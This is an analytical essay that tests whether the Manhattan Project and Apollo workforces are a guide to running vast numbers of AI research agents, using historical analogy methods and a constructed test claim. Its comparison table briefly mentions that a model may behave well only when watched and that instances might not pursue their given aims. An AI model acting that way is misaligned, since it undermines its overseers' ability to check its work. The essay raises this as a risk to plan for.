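# Judging whether past research mobilizations are a guide to AI research by the million

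## The past workforces and the AI instances being compared

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. One company already has tens of thousands of AI systems doing this work at once, and forecasters write about hundreds of thousands or millions. People who plan for that growth often compare it with two American programs: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both took on more than a hundred thousand workers within a few years and reached their goals. There are methods for judging whether, by analogy, their record is a guide to AI research on that scale or a larger one. All of them depend on knowing who worked on the old programs, what AI systems are running now, and what unit can be used to compare the two.

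### What AI systems do in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's research staff use AI, divides the work of making a new AI model into six phases, following a scheme by the research institute Epoch AI. Researchers decide what to work on, design experiments, build code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyze the results, and communicate the findings. Nearly all of this happens on a computer, and much of it is writing software, which today's AI models do well.

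A model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Any sufficiently powerful computer can load it, so a company with many such computers can run many copies at once. An instance is one running copy working on a task. Companies usually use the word "agent" for an instance that can use tools, such as a code editor, and carry on through many steps without a person approving each one. The number of instances can jump quickly because starting another takes only spare computing capacity, whereas hiring a researcher takes months and educating one takes years.

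Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers design training methods, look inside models for signs of unwanted aims, and build tests to catch models that behave well only when someone is watching. Much of this work is writing code and running experiments, as in the rest of AI research, so the same AI instances could in principle do both. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" and gives this as one of its reasons for building one. It also warns against assuming that alignment will progress as fast as capability.

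A company with this hope has to decide how much computing power to set aside for alignment, how many people to keep for checking the results, and how long to wait for those results. It has little direct evidence to base these decisions on. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research will go, and described the public's knowledge as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Outside inspection only partly fills this gap. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave high-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

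Unlike the present, a past program has a finished record and a known result. The world's total research workforce has also grown, but over decades, and planners are interested in sudden growth. They look for an earlier research surge, which is a rapid and deliberate increase in the number of people working on a research and development goal. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are among the most famous.

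### Instances at work now

In August 2026 Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents at work at one time, and Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives both figures, along with measures of how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put the company's verb in quotation marks, and it needs careful reading because leading work is more than taking part in it. The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported Anthropic as saying that Claude writes over 90 percent of its code, so AI contributes to far more than a quarter of the company's research. Both percentages can be right because writing code is only one of the six phases of the work.

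OpenAI publishes a ratio, whereas Anthropic publishes a count. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time. These figures count everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure. Use was very uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and those at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000 worth.

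eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday into 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. That makes 124 hours over a five-day working week. One instance running nonstop would log 168 hours in a full week, so OpenAI's ratio is equivalent to about three quarters of a continuously running instance per full-time researcher.

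OpenAI's ratio is surprisingly low compared with Anthropic's count. At that ratio, a company would need some 40,000 full-time researchers to keep 30,000 instances running around the clock, and no AI company has a research staff close to that size. Either Anthropic runs many more agents per employee than OpenAI, or the two companies are counting different things. Anthropic's 30,000 is the number of agents running at one moment, and it may not hold through nights and weekends. OpenAI's ratio averages over running time, and the company notes that it covers most use of coding agents. A comparison of "the number of AI researchers" at the two companies is therefore likely to be off by a factor of several in either direction.

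### Projections

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow "within a year or two" from the single-digit thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. He added that OpenAI envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. Half a year later, Anthropic had reached the tens of thousands. OpenAI announced in September that it had achieved its research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The number of instances lagged behind this capability. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, even 100,000 continuously running instances would imply a research staff of about 135,000 people. OpenAI's next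 target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also defined by ability and does not include a number of instances.

Forecasts in the millions are older and less precise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that companies would be able to run millions of copies of an automated AI researcher. That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the computers used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, and linked this to the size of computing clusters expected around 2027. Both men were estimating how many copies the machines could run. The number a company would assign to a single research goal could be lower, because customers and experiments need the same machines.

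Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a scenario in which people keep control of the direction while AI does more and more of the work. In The Decoder's summary of that scenario, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 people's work per employee. At the same ratio, a company of 5,000, which is within Ball's range for the leading developers, would do the work of 500,000 to 5 million people. That last estimate is simply an extrapolation from the ratio, and Anthropic does not forecast such a workforce for itself.

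### The Manhattan Project workforce

People usually put the Manhattan Project's workforce at between 125,000 and 130,000. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, traced this number to a once-secret personnel volume in the project's official history. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, though Statista, a data company, gives almost 130,000 for that month. Twenty-two months earlier, the project had been little more than a theoretical discussion on paper.

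Very few of these people were researchers. The official employment graph that Wellerstein reproduces shows that most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Construction peaked in early 1944, and after that most of the labor went into running the plants. The graph shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb. The construction camp at Hanford alone housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

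Two thousand out of 125,310 is 1.6 percent. This understates the share doing research, because scientists also worked under contract at universities, and engineers at the industrial firms designed the plants. But triple that figure is still under 5 percent. Statista also puts the vast majority of the June 1944 workforce in construction and only a small share in research and development.

The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, said in that same official history that its recruits came from almost every occupation, "from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners". Scientists came through contracts with universities and industrial firms, or were released by their employers. Laborers came through the federal employment service and traveling recruiters, and a trade union federation supplied most of the skilled construction craftsmen. The District paid many scientists salaries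 it thought were too high because the project could not succeed without them. The total headcount does not show how much the project depended on this small group.

Far more people passed through the project than worked on it at its peak. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires and more than 560,000 departures off the official charts through the end of 1946. Monthly turnover among construction crews averaged 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. Leaving out everyone hired after August 1945, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb during the war, which fits the National Park Service's "over 500,000" for the whole project. Anthropic's 30,000 is the number of agents at one time, so it should be compared with the peak of 125,310. The 610,000 hires would have to be compared with every agent Anthropic has ever started, a far larger number that is nearly meaningless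 because some agents finish within minutes.

### The Apollo workforce

The usual figure for Apollo is about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s. NASA historian Roger Launius broke it down in *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994). NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and its contractors' employees grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Together they total a little over 410,000, nearly nine times the 1960 total.

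These figures divide the workforce by employer and don't show how many were scientists, engineers or production workers. Apollo's contractors had to build and test rockets, spacecraft and launch sites as well as design them. Engineers probably made up a larger share of the workforce than they did at Hanford or Oak Ridge, where tens of thousands of people poured concrete or watched dials. But the 400,000 is not a count of researchers, because it includes everyone on the payroll, from rocket designers to machinists and clerks.

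An AI instance that works on alignment does research or the software engineering that supports it. The people who build data centers and make chips are much closer counterparts to the construction crews at Hanford, and no count of instances includes them. A planner who compares a million instances with 400,000 Apollo workers is therefore comparing a research staff with an entire industrial workforce.

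### Converting instances into workers

There is a second mismatch, in hours. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. An instance that runs without a break supplies the hours of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 such workers, so the conversion is

workers (in hours) = 4.2 × instances.

The table applies it to the workforces described so far, assuming that the people worked 40 hours a week and that the instances run continuously.

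| Workforce | Number at one time | Hours a week | Equivalent in 40-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, June 1944 | 125,310 people | 5.0 million | 125,310 |
| Apollo, mid-1960s | about 400,000 people | 16 million | 400,000 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | about 30,000 instances | 5.0 million | 126,000 |
| Low end of Ball's "hundreds of thousands" | 100,000 instances | 16.8 million | 420,000 |
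| A million instances | 1,000,000 instances | 168 million | 4.2 million |

By this measure, Anthropic's agents already match the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and a company would need only about 95,000 instances to match Apollo's. Both assumptions favor the AI side. Wartime staff often worked six days a week, and the factor falls from 4.2 to 3.5 if they worked 48 hours. Agents also stop when they finish a task and nobody has given them another.

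A bigger problem is that running time does not measure output. eWeek pointed out that OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays do not mean that its agents do three days of research for each day a researcher works. The figure adds up the running time of many agents working in parallel. Two agents that try the same failed idea log twice the hours of one. Hours can also understate what an instance contributes, because it may write in minutes a program that would take a person all day. The factor of 4.2 does not adjust for speed, quality or duplicated work.

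Agents also use up human time. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks fill more of the researchers' day and delay everything else, so OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity. Computing power is also a limit, and more agents with more ideas to test make the queue for it longer.

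The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job can go when only part of it can be sped up. If a tenth of the work must still pass through people at the old speed, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast, however many instances share the rest.

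Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses about five times as fast. It also cites a figure of about eight times, implied by a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had written that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, which Redwood reads as roughly forty times and considers much too high. If each doubling of researchers' speed raises the pace of progress by the same percentage (a power law), that increase is about 35 percent on Redwood's guess and about 14 percent on the forty-fold figure. All three estimates are for faster researchers. Adding more researchers at the same speed would probably help less, since some steps have to wait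 for others to finish.

A rough check with real numbers gives a similar result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the gain came from AI's own help, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If Anthropic's human staff is below 10,000, as Ball's range for the leading companies implies, then 30,000 agents running around the clock would supply more than twelve times the staff's working hours, while the pace of improvement roughly doubled. This suggests that an hour of an agent's running time is worth a good deal less than an hour of a researcher's work, but the evidence is loose because the company was already using agents a year earlier and other inputs to its research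 may have changed.

### The test claim

American officials still cite both programs when they talk about science in the age of AI. In March 2025, President Donald Trump wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the Manhattan Project "fueled the atomic era" and that Apollo "won us the space race", and asked how the country could secure its lead in AI and other technologies. Kratsios answered in July 2026 with the White House's *Science A New Golden Age*, which calls for "moonshot-scale missions" and argues that Apollo and the Human Genome Project succeeded because the government "marshaled scientific effort at a scale no single institution could match".

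That is an argument from scale, and a short step leads from it to an argument about AI instances. The following sentence takes the step, and each method described below will give its verdict on it:

> "Apollo put about 400,000 people to work within a few years and reached its goal, so a company can put a million AI instances on alignment research and expect proportional results."

The sentence was invented for testing, but parts of it resemble published claims. The White House report makes the claim in the first half, that Apollo succeeded through scale, but not the claim in the second. It expects existing institutions to slow down even the most capable AI models. It also says that breakthroughs in biomedicine appear to have become rarer despite massive increases in funding, which is not what one would expect if results were proportional to effort. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers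 could help to solve alignment, but it does not cite Apollo or promise results in proportion to effort.

Ball considers whether gains in algorithmic efficiency would rise in proportion to the number of researchers. These gains measure how much better a model a company can get each year from the same computing power, and Ball, citing Amodei, puts them at 400 percent a year for a single company. If they rose in proportion, ten times the researchers would bring 4,000 percent. Ball thinks this unlikely, because human researchers may already have been finding most of the gains worth having, and suggests that automated researchers might only double the rate to 800 percent, or raise it by a fifth, to 480 percent.

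An argument from analogy takes something true of a past case, the source case, and concludes that it will also be true of a new case, the target case. A conclusion transfers if it holds in the target case. In the test claim, the source case is Apollo between about 1961 and 1969, and the target case is one company that puts a million instances on alignment research. Apollo's workers correspond to the instances, NASA and its contractors to the company, and the Moon landing to whatever would count as success in alignment.

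The conclusion being applied from past mobilizations to AI research is that a very large and sudden workforce produces results in proportion to its size. This includes two claims, that such a workforce can reach a hard technical goal at all and that more workers produce proportionally more results. Apollo is at least an example of a large workforce reaching such a goal. But because it happened once, with one workforce and one outcome, it cannot show what 200,000 people or 4 million would have achieved.

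The ratio of AI instances to Apollo workers depends on the unit. A million instances are 2.5 times the Apollo workforce by headcount and 10.5 times by hours. The multiple would be larger still compared with Apollo's engineers and scientists alone.

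## Listing likenesses and differences

The quickest way to test the claim about Apollo is to list the likenesses and differences on a sheet of paper. Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and the historian Ernest May described this method in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a guide for officials who use history to make decisions. They taught a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers. According to The New York Review of Books, they found that their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly used historical comparisons to support decisions they already thought right. Neustadt and May did not expect to break this habit, but they wanted officials to examine a comparison before acting on it, so they divided the examination into steps that a busy staff could follow.

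### Neustadt and May's steps

Officials first sort what they believe about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear, and what they presume, meaning what they treat as true without checking. In *Thinking in Time*, a Field Grade Leader article for military planners about the book, Army strategist Rick Chersicla notes that the Army already separates facts from assumptions in much the same way. Sorting keeps people working out what the problem is a little longer before they consider what to do about it.

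Neustadt and May also ask for the story, a practice they took from Avram Goldberg, who ran the New England grocery chain Stop and Shop and would ask his managers to "tell me the story" instead of asking what the problem was. A story has dates, so officials can draw a timeline from the earliest date that seems significant and ask who did what, where, how and why. The Carter administration skipped this step in 1979, when senior officials heard of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Some treated it as a new provocation, and nobody asked when it had arrived. It had almost certainly been there since 1962. By the time the officials found this out, opponents of a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union had spent months using the brigade to discredit the treaty.

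Then officials write down every past case that people use as a comparison and list the likenesses and differences for each. Chersicla puts this step before the story, but both steps come before any discussion of options.

Truman's response to the invasion of South Korea in June 1950 shows what the lists are for. He thought of Japan's move into Manchuria in 1931, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. Neustadt and May agreed with his decision to send troops but criticized his later attempt to conquer North Korea, which brought China into the war. As they saw it, the League of Nations had failed in the 1930s because it did not stop the aggressors and restore the old borders, so the comparison justified driving the North Koreans out of the South but not conquering the North. So an analogy can support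 one part of a plan and have no bearing on the next. Similarly, Apollo could be evidence that a huge workforce can succeed without being evidence that results grow in proportion to its size.

The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, from a Harvard project that continues May and Neustadt's work, gives May's rule of thumb for the lists. A person writes the analogy at the top of a page, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities in one column and differences in the other. Anyone who cannot find at least three of each should consult a historian. Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) has a milder version, in which an analogy with fewer than three of each needs further discussion. Both versions test how well someone knows the two cases. A person who fills both columns knows enough to discuss the analogy, but it may still be wrong.

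Options come last in the method. Donato's example of success is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which happened long before Neustadt and May's book. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Pearl Harbor, argued about the comparison, and treated it as a reason against the strike. They dropped weaker comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Donato adds that it would be simplistic to credit good use of history with ending the crisis. Neustadt and May also chose which successes and failures to study, so their case studies illustrate the method but don't show how often it improves a decision.

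### The swine flu decision of 1976

Neustadt had studied one of the failures closely. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), he and Fineberg investigated how the American government came to plan to vaccinate the entire population against a disease that then disappeared.

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an Army training center in New Jersey, and one recruit died after an overnight hike. Laboratories found a swine flu virus in his samples and in a few others. By March the count was one death, thirteen sick men, and up to 500 recruits who had apparently caught the virus and fought it off. Investigators had looked elsewhere in New Jersey, in other Army camps and abroad, but found no other case of swine flu passing between people.

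Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, 500,000 of them in the United States. On March 10 a committee of outside experts met at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) to advise on vaccine for the next flu season. If its members had drawn May's line down a page, the facts in Neustadt and Fineberg's account would have given them something like this:

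| Similar to 1918 | Different from 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus belonged to the same type | It had killed one person, in one camp |
| It could pass from person to person | Investigators had found no spread outside the camp |
| Young adults were at risk, since nobody under 50 had antibodies from an earlier infection | Doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many in 1918 |
| Soldiers were among the victims | Manufacturers could have a vaccine ready before the next flu season |
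| | The same type of virus had been mild when it last circulated, in the 1920s |

The lists easily pass May's test, but one likeness, the involvement of soldiers, is ambiguous. Many soldiers died in 1918, which made Fort Dix look ominous. But Walter Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief, also considered that recruits were an unusual group and might be the only people affected.

The experts already knew almost everything in the table, so two lists would have told them little new. In *Sencer Decides*, the chapter on the meeting, Neustadt and Fineberg report that no one expected a literal repeat of 1918, because antibiotics would hold down the death rate. Few thought the virus would be as severe as in 1918, though none would say it was sure to be mild. But the experts had no agreement on how much each entry mattered.

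The experts never compared odds, for example. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent, while the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought it very likely. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo for his superiors, up to President Gerald Ford, that described widespread swine flu as "a strong possibility". They could not have guessed from that phrase that most of the experts thought the odds were at least four to one against a pandemic.

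They also didn't settle what would change their minds. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunize everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. Neustadt and May later made "Alexander's question" part of their method, in which decision makers ask what new evidence would overturn a presumption before they rely on it. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of the 1978 report, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a possible answer, which was to make the vaccine at once but start mass immunization only after a second outbreak of a stated size.

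Sencer divided his memo into "Facts" and "Assumptions", which looks like Neustadt and May's first step of sorting beliefs into known and presumed. That step only helps if people find their presumptions, and Sencer left out most of the assumptions the plan depended on. Neustadt and Fineberg list more than a dozen, including that one dose per person would be enough, that the public would accept the vaccine, that three months would be long enough to vaccinate everyone, and that Congress would not have to pass a law on liability. Sencer also listed as a fact the theory that severe epidemics recur about every ten years, which rested on thin evidence.

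The 1957 and 1968 pandemics also served as analogies. Both had followed major changes in the flu virus, so leading experts assumed that another pandemic would follow the change seen at Fort Dix. In both years the vaccine had reached Americans too late, and health officials had been holding workshops on how to do better. Sencer's plan responded to those failures as much as to 1918. It combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had about two weeks to start buying the eggs in which they grow vaccine, but the government could have decided on mass immunization later.

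Ford announced that the government would "inoculate every man, woman and child in the United States", as History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't* reports. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, according to Literal's *The Swine Flu Affair*, a summary of the report, and the disease never reappeared. Officials suspended the program in December.

This outcome does not prove that the experts were wrong to take 1918 seriously, since most of them had thought a pandemic unlikely and wanted protection in case it came. The World Health Organization recommended waiting to see what happened, but Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, found that limits on what its member states could produce drove that recommendation, so it isn't good evidence that the organization read history better. The clearest mistake in the American plan was to commit to vaccinating everyone before anyone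 had said what evidence would justify it.

### The lists for Apollo and a million instances

When a planner sorts the test claim into known, unclear and presumed, the split falls near the word "so". Apollo's large workforce, its rapid growth and the Moon landing are known. A company's ability to put a million AI instances on alignment research is presumed, since Anthropic's 30,000 agents fall far short of that number. Proportional results are also presumed, as is the unstated premise that Apollo reached the Moon because its workforce was so large.

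NASA and its contractors already employed about 46,500 people in 1960, the year before Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Apollo was therefore a fast expansion of an existing organization. The contractors' workforce peaked in 1965, four years before anyone walked on the Moon. The test claim does not mention any such delay, but a company that took Apollo as its guide should expect one between assembling its workforce and reaching its goal.

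Other analogies include the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project. Anyone who converts AI instances into a number of workers is also making a less visible analogy, between an instance and an employee. Each of these analogies should have its own page. The table below covers Apollo.

| Feature | Apollo | A million instances on alignment research | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Land people on the Moon and return them safely by the end of the 1960s (known) | No agreed point at which alignment counts as solved (known) | Different |
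| Money | Congress paid, and raised spending steeply in the early 1960s (known) | AI companies spend heavily on computing power (known); how much they would give to alignment on this scale (unclear) | Partly similar |
| Urgency | A deadline and a Soviet rival (known) | Companies and countries compete over AI's capabilities (known); the same pressure would speed up alignment (presumed) | Partly similar |
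| Physical construction | Rockets, spacecraft and launch sites (known) | Code and experiments, on machines that other people build (known) | Different |
| Headcount | About 400,000 at the peak, in many trades (known) | A million, all doing research or software engineering (presumed) | Similar in scale |
| Pace of growth | Nearly ninefold in about five years (known) | About 33-fold from Anthropic's 30,000 (known); how long it would take (unclear) | Similar, if it happens quickly |
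| Similarity among workers | People with different training and employers (known) | Copies of one model or a few (presumed) | Different |
| Ease of checking results | Tests and flights showed whether the equipment worked (known) | A model may behave well only when someone is watching (known) | Different |
| Learning on the job | Staff gained experience from one mission to the next (known) | How much instances would carry over from task to task (unclear) | Unclear |
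| Trust in personnel | Staff wanted the landing to succeed (presumed) | Instances would pursue the aims given to them (presumed) | Unclear |
| Onboarding | New staff needed time to learn the work (known) | A new copy starts with the same abilities as the others (known) | Different |
| Review capacity | Supervisors could keep up with the work (presumed) | People could check enough of a million instances' output (presumed) | Unclear |

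Four rows show at least a partial likeness, five show a difference, and three are unclear. The analogy passes May's test, and counting any further would be a mistake. According to FPRI (2016), a foreign policy institute, the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities, so even a good analogy normally has a longer list of differences.

An equal number of likenesses and differences can be just as uninformative. One of the people behind the Belfer Center's manifesto compared China and the United States today with the European powers of 1914 and found seven of each. He concluded that war in the next decade was more likely than he had thought before the exercise, though still unlikely. A tie could not have changed his estimate, so he must have given some entries more weight than others, but the lists do not show which. In The Strategist's *Another Munich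 crisis*, a commentary on comparing the war in Ukraine with Czechoslovakia in 1938, the hidden step is deciding that the shared features determine the outcome and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant.

Anyone who believes the test claim has made the same kind of decision about the goal, the construction work and the makeup of the workforce. The goal is hard to dismiss. Apollo aimed at a single event that would either happen or not, so "proportional results" has no obvious meaning for the landing itself. A workforce 2.5 times as large could not have landed on the Moon 2.5 times as successfully. Alignment research produces partial results that a company could count, such as a better training method or a new test for deception, but nobody knows how many of them would add up to success.

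Physical construction could count for or against the claim. A research team that doesn't have to build a rocket may get results sooner. But engineers could divide the rocket into stages, engines and guidance systems and give them to different contractors, and alignment research may be harder to divide. Copies of one model might work together easily, or they might all make the same mistake. Choosing between these readings requires a theory of what causes research to succeed, which Neustadt and May's procedure does not include.

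Whoever fills in the table also chooses which years to compare. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a nine-page memo on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful analogy for the American war there. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had half a million troops in a major war that was unpopular at home, while the United States had only a small commitment and a newly elected government with overwhelming support. The New York Review of Books, following Neustadt and May, objects that he picked the wrong year. France in 1950 or 1951, before its heavy losses, looked much more like the United States in 1965, and by 1968 the United States looked more like France in 1954.

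The test claim involves a similar choice, because it uses Apollo's peak workforce and final success. An AI company with 30,000 agents is closer in headcount to NASA and its contractors in 1960, when nobody knew whether a landing was possible. A fair comparison would be based on what a planner could have predicted then.

Bundy's memo followed the form of the method but served to defend a policy. Mumford (2015) argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the attacks of September 11, 2001, leaders have more often chosen analogies to justify policies rather than to reach them. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, and opponents compared the war with Vietnam. An earlier example comes from the Suez crisis of 1956, when British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's leader with Hitler in a letter to President Eisenhower, hoping to win American support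 for military action.

A company that wants to run a million instances would have a similar reason to compare its plan to Apollo rather than to a large program that failed. Listing likenesses and differences in two columns does little to prevent this if the person who wants the conclusion also fills them in. It would help if someone who doubts the plan filled in the "different" column and chose the years.

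### One case or many

In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, the political scientist Alexander George (1999) credited Neustadt and May with warning officials against relying on a single analogy, but objected that they never explained how to draw lessons correctly from many cases of the same thing. In his own method, which he called structured, focused comparison, the researcher asks the same questions about every case and looks only at the features that bear on the problem. Over thirty years he applied it to deterrence, crisis management and other recurring tasks of foreign policy, looking for conditional generalizations, which state the circumstances in which a strategy tends to succeed or fail.

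George's criticism applies fully to Apollo. The program had a fixed goal, generous funding, a rival and a huge workforce together, so no study of Apollo alone can separate the effect of the workforce from the rest. A research surge with the same money and urgency but a vague goal would be more informative than further detail about Apollo, particularly if the surge failed. For each such program, a researcher following George would ask how clear the goal was, how people checked the results, how fast the workforce grew, and what the program produced.

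Some of May's successors now work this way. The Belfer Center's manifesto describes a search for precedents for the Islamic State that began with 50 brutal, fanatical movements. It also describes a study of 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The manifesto praises Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff, who had collected 350 cases of financial crisis from eight centuries. In late 2008 and early 2009, when others expected a quick recovery, the two economists used these cases to argue, correctly, that recessions caused by financial crises last much longer than ordinary ones.

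There are not 350 programs the size of Apollo, and a planner who widens the search to find more cases has to decide which ones belong. George also did not think that general findings could replace analysis of the case at hand. An official who knows when deterrence usually works must still find out whether those conditions hold today. A planner with a good generalization about research surges would likewise need something like the table above to check whether a million AI instances meet its conditions. George's method can show which rows of the table matter, and Neustadt and May's records what is in them for a particular case.

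### Uses that need little similarity

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that an analogy is only good for predicting that what happened before will happen again. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the history of nuclear technology. Critics often dismiss the comparison because AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts that these differences are significant but still finds the comparison useful, because much of what scholars do with it does not depend on close similarity.

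Some writers borrow a concept, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI. That is the idea that two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other. In the AI version, rivals refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the computing infrastructure the other would need.

Others look to past cases for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that rivals are unlikely to see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

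The same history can also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes it easier to propose something similar for AI. Differences between the two cases can be useful too. Many scholars have asked whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they learned from the poor fit that controlling chips may be more practical than inspecting software.

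The review shows how scholars use the analogy, but not that the resulting policies would work, because almost none has been tried. Julia Morse, a political scientist, was more cautious in a talk announced as the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future* (2025). She thinks each past governing body reflects its own political opportunities and constraints, many of which don't fit AI well.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, looks for similarity on only a few named features when comparing AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. AI that poses serious risks, costs a great deal to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. AI that poses minimal risks may suit the looser model used for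 the internet. Genetic engineering might be the better guide for AI that is both easy to obtain and potentially very dangerous. AI can therefore have several precedents, and the right one depends on the kind of AI.

Before he wrote with Neustadt, May had recommended something similar in a 1973 book, quoted in Kritik Bakis' *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History*. He argued that a responsible use of analogies was "to point out criteria for a choice". The Apollo analogy can be used this way for alignment research, to raise the questions of what would count as finished, how long after the hiring peak the results would come, and who would check that the separate pieces of work fit together. These are good questions even if an AI instance does not resemble an engineer. The test claim requires a much closer resemblance to Apollo, because it predicts how much a million instances would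 achieve.

### The verdict on the test claim

Before acting on that prediction, a company would have to answer the questions that went unanswered in 1976. Its planners should state their odds that a million instances would produce ten times as many sound results as 100,000. They should also state what would change their minds, such as a trial in which doubling the number of instances working on a fixed set of alignment problems raised the number of sound results by only a tenth. They should separate decisions that have different deadlines, which Sencer did not do. A company may have to order computing power years ahead, but it can wait for the trial before deciding how many instances to assign to alignment, or how many human reviewers it can do without.

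Neustadt and May's procedure allows Apollo as a comparison, since there are more than three likenesses and more than three differences. The table cannot show whether the likenesses in money, urgency and scale outweigh the differences in the goal and the workers, so it remains open whether a very large AI workforce could reach a hard goal in alignment. None of the twelve rows is evidence for proportional results, so expecting them remains a presumption.

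## Finding which differences change the outcome

A planner still has to find out which of the twelve rows in the Apollo table matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* rejects simply counting, where every likeness adds a little support for the conclusion and every difference takes a little away, because this rule lends support to absurd conclusions. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, having the same color among swans corresponds to having the same length among line segments. The two relations share the same logic. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, so by the counting rule there would be some reason to expect line segments of equal length to gather in groups too. The shared logic gives no reason to expect this, because it has nothing to do with why swans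 flock.

Officials make more plausible versions of this mistake. According to Garfinkle (2001), in *How to Learn Lessons from History*, the Clinton administration treated the Kosovo crisis of 1998 as another Bosnia and ignored differences that mattered as much as the similarities. American officials were shocked when the Serbs held out through 78 days of bombing.

### Links inside each case

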